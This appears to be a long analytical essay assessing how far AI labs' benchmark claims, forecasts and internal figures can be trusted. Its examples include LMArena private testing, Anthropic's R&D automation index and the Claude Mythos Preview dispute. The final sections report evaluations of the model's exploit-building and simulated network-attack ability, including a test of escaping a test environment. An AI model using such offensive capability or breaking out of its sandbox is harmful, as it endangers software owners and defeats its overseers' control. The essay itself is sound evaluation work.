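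### Picking the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into ratings like those used in chess. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that people were now judging billions of dollars of investment by these ratings.

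*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests on LMArena's leaderboard, covering 243 models. It found that LMArena let labs test several versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, but LMArena doesn't dispute that labs test versions privately. It says that it published this policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test versions privately.

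Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ, because different visitors ask different questions and have different tastes. A lab that publishes only the highest score is then publishing the luckiest. Statisticians often estimate the highest of N such scores with a simple formula:

expected highest score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the true ability that all the versions share, and σ is the standard deviation of the random error in each score. With 27 versions, the formula puts the best score 2.6 standard deviations above μ, but it is accurate only when N is very large. The exact figure for 27 is about 2.0.

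How much this matters depends on the size of σ, which the two sides dispute. LMArena objects that the researchers illustrated the effect with an arbitrary figure. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that a lab gains only about 11 rating points by testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal versions scores, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so LMArena's estimate implies a σ of about 5 points. Picking the best of 27 equal versions would then gain about 10 points. On the chess scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of its contests. A user would find that difference hard to notice, but it could change the order of models that are nearly tied.

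A lab gains more from choosing its best score when there are fewer votes. The researchers had entered the same model twice and received ratings of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied that this was ordinary noise, because the first rating had a margin of 27 points either way and the second had one of about 20. That is surely right, but a lab that chooses its best score benefits from this noise. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error (σ) was between 10 and 14 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would gain 20 to 28 points on average.

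LMArena also argues that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the published model, and that picking the best version is good if the versions really differ. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the versions' true abilities and 5 points for the random error. The best of 27 versions would then score about 41 points above the average, and about 39 of those points would reflect real ability. Customers would benefit if the lab sold them that version.

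*Nobody's Perfect* reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one developers could get. Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that they "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Promoting a different version is worse than choosing a lucky score, because further voting on that version would not have shown customers how good the released one was. Still, not every Llama 4 score was necessarily wrong. In Epoch's comparison, the released Llama 4 Maverick had the largest overstatement of the eight models, but it was only 2.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

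Testing many versions on the site also brings a lab more votes and more visitors' questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows how much training on similar questions can raise a score, but not how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

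### Contamination and other ways to raise a score

Rerunning a benchmark won't reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will repeat them to any tester. A better check uses questions that were unpublished when the lab trained the model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes such a test with puzzles from LeetCode, a programming website. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse on puzzles that appeared after the models' release or after their training data ended. The overview treats this as a sign of contamination but warns that such comparisons can be noisy, since there may be few new questions. Software that searches the training data for test questions can also miss paraphrases.

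A lab can contaminate its training data unintentionally, because popular benchmarks are all over the internet and labs train their models on much of it. Keeping questions secret helps, and Epoch's FrontierMath scores generally come from unpublished problems. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which keeping tests private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks and moved them further from it on a few. The simulation is too simplified to show how often scores move further from satisfaction in real life, but it is a useful warning that a secret test can measure something users don't care about.

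The choice of prompt can also produce flattering scores. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can search and compare it. The researchers ran each model with many plausible prompts and found that most developers had reported a score above the median for those prompts. They call this "prompt hacking" but say it needn't be deliberate. Someone who tries several prompts while building a model will naturally keep the one that works best, and may never think of the others as tests that should have been reported.

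Prompts seem to matter less for newer models on simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with an OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, a range that could be due to chance on such a short test. Majority voting, which means taking several answers and choosing the most common, can make more difference. *Large Language Models* reports that it raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 77.9% to 86.7%. The higher score fairly describes what the model can do with many attempts, but a customer who asks once should expect the lower one.

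### Which harness gives the right score?

Harnesses make a much larger difference on long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Epoch found that changing the harness alone could shift GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The gap was larger still on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize confirmed that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the specialised one.

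Epoch advises that a standard harness is usually good enough for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. To find out the most that AI can do, it recommends using the best tools available for each model, even though that makes comparisons harder. By this reasoning, 62.7% is the right figure for ranking Astra against its rivals, and 99.9% is better evidence that AI can solve these puzzles at all. Putting the 99.9% beside rivals' scores from the standard harness in a launch announcement would confuse these two purposes.

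Outsiders can also get a score that is too low, so if their first score is lower than the lab's, they may have made a mistake. Epoch ran open-weight models through various companies' servers and found that some servers cut answers short or returned nothing, and that the problem was worst for newer models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on a test of customer-service tasks when testers used the company's own interface instead of the standard one. MiniMax had an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone with access to both interfaces could check the claim.

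Labs also choose how to present their rivals. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% by the following day. Astra's reported lead therefore went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15, though neither model had changed.

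OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the changes hurt Astra's relative position. For example, two Anthropic models gained nearly two points each on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because labs are often still adjusting the model and its settings days before a launch. He wants companies to say what they changed when they revise a score. OpenAI did disclose one important choice, in a note saying that its scores were the maximum "at any effort", which means they showed Astra at its best.

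### What labs leave out

Labs have a wide choice of benchmarks to report. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in 11 developers' announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model, and 63.2% were used by only one developer, so readers couldn't use them to compare different developers' announcements.

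Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" and put their market position ahead of scientific comparison. We would expect this pattern if developers picked the tests that suited them. But it could also arise because a coding model and a video model need different tests, or because developers replace old benchmarks that have become too easy. The researchers looked only at public announcements, so a lab might have reported less flattering results in a system card. They also lacked the most important information, which is what tests developers ran but didn't disclose.

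Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, dated from 2020 to 2026, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere, perhaps from tests with different prompts or harnesses. Developers had rerun the rival models under the same conditions as their own in only eight reports.

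These counts call for some caution because Türkoğlu had AI models read and classify the reports. A program confirmed that the models' quotations were real, but no human had checked the classifications. The sample also provides no direct evidence about closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. For open-weight models, a missing outside evaluation is less worrying than it may seem, because anyone can download the model and test it later. But news coverage and investors' first impressions come from the launch, when the developer's own figures are often the only ones available.

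Outsiders can reproduce a lab's score exactly without adding support for its broader claim about an ability such as "reasoning", because the test may not measure that ability well. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half had either a disputed definition of what they were supposed to measure or no definition. Baack and colleagues found a similar problem with popular tests of general knowledge, whose creators claimed to measure knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly asked about science and mathematics.

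### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI has exposed weaknesses in tests that labs use to promote their models. In February 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems, about 82 in total, make up roughly one in six of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. It has also published an audit that undermines SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark.

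OpenAI would have had little reason to publish these audits if it cared only about impressive numbers. The contamination finding was the more damaging one, because it implied that some published scores, including OpenAI's own, were too high. The faulty checks had made models look worse than they were. However, the admission may not have hurt OpenAI much. Once the leading models all have similar scores on a benchmark, it no longer helps any of them stand out, and a lab may be glad to see it retired. The audits are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers care whether tests are accurate, but weaker evidence that its marketing staff will choose a representative score for the next launch.

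### Do labs invent, inflate or select their results?

None of these cases shows a lab inventing a score, so they don't support the version of the profit-motive argument in which labs' claims are false. However, we can't judge from the close match on GPQA Diamond how accurate labs are about models and tests they keep private.

Labs' published results are sometimes inflated. Meta promoted a version of Llama 4 that developers couldn't get, and OpenAI's preview of o3 gave an exaggerated idea of the model it later sold. These cases support some skepticism about labs' scores, but not the same discount for every score. Taking 10 points off every GPQA Diamond result because of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given the wrong score for all eight models in Epoch's comparison, while a reader who took 10 points off o3's FrontierMath score would still have expected too much from the product. It is more useful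 to check whether the lab tested the model it is selling and how much computing power it used in the test.

The claim that labs select favorable results has the most support. Labs choose which model version, prompt, harness, number of attempts and benchmark to use, and the choices they publish tend to make the model look good. Together, these choices can matter far more than dishonesty about any single result. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are both accurate, yet the gap between them is more than 30 times the average gap between the developers' figures and Epoch's on GPQA Diamond.

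It is harder to say how much of this is due to money. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied included the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and some of the reports in Türkoğlu's sample came from academic researchers, who also want their models to look good. The drug-trial researchers could compare company-funded studies with others, but nobody seems to have compared commercial and nonprofit AI developers in a similar way. Without that comparison, critics can show that labs select their results, but not how much less they would do so if they had nothing to sell.

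## How have the labs' forecasts and internal figures fared?

The best-known forecasts from lab leaders have tended to get the direction of change right but predict it too early. The labs' internal figures are harder to check for accuracy because outsiders don't have the records behind them.

Forecasts and internal figures are harder to check than benchmark scores. People may disagree about what a forecast meant by the time its date arrives. Outsiders can't recalculate an internal figure, such as the share of a company's code that AI writes, without the company's permission.

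### How to grade a forecast

Grading a forecast fairly requires its exact wording, its deadline and the forecaster's stated confidence. Someone who gives a forecast a 75% chance should be wrong a quarter of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence against them. Three misses out of three would be much more damaging, because that would happen less than 2% of the time if the 75% figures were accurate and the forecasts were independent. Executives often avoid being graded by saying that something "may" happen, which is true whether or not it does.

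The choice of forecasts also matters, because critics tend to remember the labs' misses and the labs remember their own hits. In March 2025 Dario Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help with programming within five years. That was a good forecast, but he chose the example himself. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of a year or two is small for a forecast made in 2019 but very large for one that was due in six months.

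The three forecasts below are famous and their dates have passed, but they are too few to show how wrong lab leaders usually are. A better method would be to choose forecasts by a rule set before looking at the results, such as including every dated forecast a chief executive made in a particular year.

### Three forecasts that have come due

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was talking about programming in general, so his first forecast would be correct only if AI was writing 90% of the world's code by 10 September 2025.

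The forecast failed, and would have failed even if he had meant only his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code the company merged (accepted into its main software) at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Other companies had less reason to use Claude so heavily. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. That figure leaves out rival tools and private projects, so AI's share of the world's code could be much higher.

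Amodei was still right that a very large change was coming. Anthropic says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code before February 2025. It would have been sensible to plan for AI to write most of a leading lab's code by mid-2026, but not to fire programmers in September 2025. Amodei said that people would still have to decide what a program should do and check whether its design was secure.

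He gave no probability for the 90% forecast. In the same conversation, he put "70 or 80 percent" confidence in a broader prediction, that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The earliest date for that prediction is March 2027.

Sam Altman's forecast is harder to grade. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce, according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). He didn't say how many agents or companies he had in mind, so a few programmers using agents could satisfy the first half of the forecast, and "may" makes it almost impossible to refute.

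The second half looks about a year early, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at OpenAI's customer prices. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also thought this way of working took off in 2026, at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else. If agents had barely changed the work of a typical OpenAI researcher by the end of 2025, they probably hadn't changed the output of many other companies.

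#### Did OpenAI build its research intern?

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline "according to our measurements". It used "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

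Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The complaint is fair, but part of the definition predates the results. In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) described the goal as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. The March version called the intern "autonomous", while the September version had it working under human direction. Real interns also work under direction, so the two descriptions may mean the same thing, but the later one is easier to satisfy.

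OpenAI's evidence that the system works is mixed. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks lasting several days probably needed help even more often. Agents were also improving rapidly during this period, so those of September may have needed less help than those of the spring.

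OpenAI announced that its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

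OpenAI admitted several of these problems. It called its measurements preliminary and said that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the individual figures suggested. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same weekend calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Based on the published evidence, OpenAI has plausibly met its own definition, but an outsider would need to see the tasks to confirm it.

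### Forecasters with less to sell

There is little good evidence that people with no AI models to sell make better forecasts, as they should if money were the main reason for these errors. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. They later found that real progress had been roughly 65 to 75% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, two years of predicted progress would take between 32 and 37 months.

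They were therefore also too early, although they were warning people about AI rather than selling it. People who expect AI to advance quickly may be more likely both to join a lab and to write scenarios like this one. If so, lab leaders may have been optimistic before they had a financial interest in AI, and might have been optimistic without one.

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records, found that its experts had predicted scores that were too low on several benchmarks. An investor who ignored the labs and relied on these experts would have underestimated how fast test scores would rise.

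The errors may point in different directions partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. The institute's experts underestimated how well models would do on tests, while Amodei and Altman overestimated how much work people would give those models. Both errors can occur together because a company can take years to reorganise its work around a tool that already does well in tests. A forecaster could therefore have predicted AI's abilities correctly and still been wrong about its use.

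This comparison shows that people without a profit motive also make errors of this size, but it doesn't show that executives would have made the same forecasts if they had owned no shares. To measure the effect of money, we would need lab leaders and independent forecasters to answer the same questions on the same day, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs with different sponsors.

Amodei's choice of deadline also suggests that he believed his forecast, though sincerity doesn't make him good at predicting dates. He chose a deadline six months away, on a subject that every programmer could check. An executive who wanted to impress investors without getting caught would have been safer making predictions about 2035.

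### Why did Altman and Amodei change their predictions about jobs?

In 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20%. Altman had repeatedly said that some kinds of jobs, such as customer support, would disappear entirely. Both men sounded much more reassuring in May 2026. Straight Arrow's *Why AI CEOs are rewriting their workforce predictions ahead of IPOs* reports that Amodei told a conference in New York he believed AI would make people more productive rather than replace them. In an interview on 26 May, Altman said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong".

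Anthropic confidentially filed for an IPO on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own filing soon after. The timing makes it natural to suspect that the executives softened their message for investors and for politicians who might tax or regulate AI.

But Altman also gave a reason unrelated to the filing. He had expected more job losses by 2026 than he had seen. An honest forecaster would rightly have softened his predictions in public on that evidence, but so would an executive preparing a share sale that spring, so the change is weak evidence for either explanation.

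Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University, suggested a third explanation to Straight Arrow. He thinks AI executives make provocative predictions and then reverse them to stay in the news before their companies go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said small investors "will buy the story, not the model". Publicity may well be part of it, but this theory explains both the prediction and its reversal, so we can't use it to work out which was sincere. Smeaton says AI's future effect on jobs is unclear.

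If hiring of young office workers fell sharply and the two executives went on sounding reassuring, the commercial explanation for their reversal would look much stronger. Even without that evidence, the reversal is a good reason not to base a view of the labour market on what either man says, and it weakens any argument that cites their 2025 warnings as expert testimony.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude do?

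Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code it merges. Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so this figure doesn't mean that the company needs only a fifth as many programmers or makes progress five times as fast. The Decoder reports an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output but says that the real gain in productivity is unclear. People at Anthropic still have to review the code, and the company says that this is now the bottleneck.

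Anthropic refers to this problem as Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task makes up a share p of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole project then goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. Coding would have to take up at least 57% of the work for an eightfold speed-up in coding to double the pace of the whole project.

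This explains how two of Anthropic's statements can both be true. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

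The second statement is more useful for estimating how quickly AI will improve itself. It also goes against Anthropic's interest in impressing investors, so it deserves more trust than a boast would. But a modest figure may suit the company in its dealings with governments, because a claim that AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research would strengthen the case for regulation and tighter safeguards.

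There is also some doubt about how well Anthropic can measure this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the company's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion about its models' research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's own research suggests that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't directly apply to the August figure, but it shows that a cautious claim can also rest on weak evidence.

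#### Claude as judge of its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of the task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work, for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

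IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude, acting as a judge, chose the level of AI contribution.

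Claude can examine far more tasks than a human team could, but a second copy may share the first's mistakes. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, for example, the second copy may not notice. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of judgment, since a reader of old Slack messages can't always tell close direction from supervision. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, and if the judge had moved a tenth of that up to AL4, the headline figure would have been about 32% instead of 26%.

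The increase since February is more believable than the exact level. A judge that was equally generous throughout would also have found plenty of AL4 work in February, so generosity alone can't easily explain a rise from less than 1%. The rise also fits with the rapid growth in agent use at OpenAI over the same months, but OpenAI has similar interests, and its figures measure something different.

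Outsiders may eventually be able to check the index. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other labs could produce the same measure, with third parties validating the results. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) adds that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to its employees' access. These evaluators could take a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks, ask the people who did them what happened, and compare their answers with Claude's ratings.

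### Who discovered the enzyme system?

It was also unclear how much Claude had done by itself to discover the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The company said its AI had taken the first steps of the discovery "on its own". Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that it was "essentially the same finding".

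The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of Mestre's side. He first found the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". A biotechnology company he had advised included the enzymes in a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor. His group had not published its later findings. But he had used Claude for years to write code and draft documents, and had shared with it a draft of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes.

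Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this material to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not see them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic had acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the enzyme. The company claimed credit for noticing the repeating DNA pattern beside it, which suggested that the two worked together.

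Mestre has good evidence that he found the repeating pattern first. He says that his group had found it more than a year before the announcement. *New York Times* reporters examined his messages, figures and other records, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and others had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years. Anthropic could still be right that nobody had published the pattern.

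The evidence that Claude learned of the system from Mestre is much weaker. He points out that the enzymes are rare, that the pattern is hard to distinguish from random DNA, and that Claude analysed the same 2022 experiment that his group had used. But Anthropic's agents searched a huge database, and two groups looking for the same kind of enzyme could easily choose the same public data. Mestre said that "coincidences happen" and that he couldn't be sure. He also has a stake in the dispute, since he could lose credit for years of work.

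Even without private conversations, Claude might have encountered the enzymes in ordinary training data, because patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing. Seeing them there wouldn't necessarily have taught it about the repeating pattern.

Whether Claude worked independently matters more for judging its abilities than who was first. If it found the pattern in 21 hours without Mestre's work, it matched what specialists had taken years to develop, and their unpublished results would support its finding. If it had learned the pattern from his manuscript, the announcement would be much stronger evidence of Claude's memory than of its ability to make discoveries. An outsider could help settle the question by inspecting the training data, the agents' records and the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents. The company has described those instructions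 in general terms, but its report did not include the exact prompts.

Anthropic has already lost a customer over the episode. Mestre had begun using Claude Science, a version of the product for researchers, only a month before the announcement, and is now moving his projects to other companies' models.

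## Was Claude Mythos Preview withheld for safety or for publicity?

Safety concerns best explain how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, although the company also benefited from the publicity and may have wanted it. The dispute mixed up two questions: whether the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic said, and why the company limited access to it. Answering one doesn't settle the other, since a lab could withhold a powerful model for publicity or withhold a weak one because it sincerely believed the model was dangerous.

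### From the announcement to the release of Fable 5

Fortune revealed the model's existence in March 2026, after a data leak. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available. Instead, it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had equally powerful tools. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use.

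The company's security researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They said it had already found thousands of serious flaws, one of them 27 years old.

Outsiders couldn't check most of this because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped criminals. In the meantime, Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the flaws it thought most severe, so the 198 reports may not represent the rest. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some secret reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of alerting the software's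 owner. The fingerprints would reveal if Anthropic later substituted a different report, but they don't show that the flaws are serious.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was less alarming than much of the news coverage. It said the company was withholding the model largely because of the model's hacking skills, but that Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this and that catastrophic risks remained low. By contrast, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early.

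Anthropic confidentially filed for its IPO on 1 June, and on 9 June it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and usually passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Partners who already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same model as Fable 5 in a different configuration.

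Gary Marcus thought the release showed that Anthropic had withheld the model for publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summed up Anthropic's method as "Scare, hype, release" and compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there. He pointed out that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement.

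### Could the model really hack?

Anthropic's most striking test result came from the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in version 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, then fixed them. Anthropic gave its models 50 types of crash from that version and asked them to build an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to take control. It ran five trials for each type, 250 in all. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which normally limits what an attack can reach.

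Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of the trials. But Anthropic reports that almost every success used the same two flaws. When it repeated the test without the crashes from those two flaws, the figure fell to 4.4%. *Firefox 147*, an online guide to the system card, takes the percentages from its charts:

| Model | Full control | Full or partial control | Full control, two flaws removed | Full or partial control, two flaws removed |
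|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The full test results match the separate account by Carlini and colleagues, who counted 181 working exploits and 29 cases of partial control.

Critics are right that Mythos Preview did not have a 72% chance of breaking into an up-to-date copy of Firefox, but it was still a real improvement over Opus 4.6. With the same two easy flaws available, Opus 4.6 took full control in 0.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 72%, about 90 times as often. A real attacker would also choose the easiest flaw. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still got partial control in about four out of five trials, but it took full control in only 4.4%.

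#### Simulated attacks on a company's network

Better evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

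The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Outside testers whose results appear in the system card found that the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software.

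The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two versions with an even chance of success on each attempt would differ by at least as much as the newer and earlier versions did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier one had never finished, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, so by then Anthropic's original result was no longer unique.

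#### What did the smaller models find?

The most popular argument against Mythos Preview, that small, cheap models could find the same flaws, came from AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave eight models the faulty section of code from one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight found it. Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

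These models had much more help than Mythos Preview. AISLE had already picked out the right section of code, explained what it did and, for the OpenBSD flaw, hinted at what to look for. Mythos Preview was given a short request to find a security flaw and had to search a whole project. Most of the small models also raised false alarms. When AISLE showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly accepted it every time. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

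AISLE then ran a fairer test, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple program had cheap models examine every file in a project and then check their own findings. Given the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in only one of 18. The company also scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files with a very cheap OpenAI model and found previously unknown bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All this work cost less than $100 in model fees.

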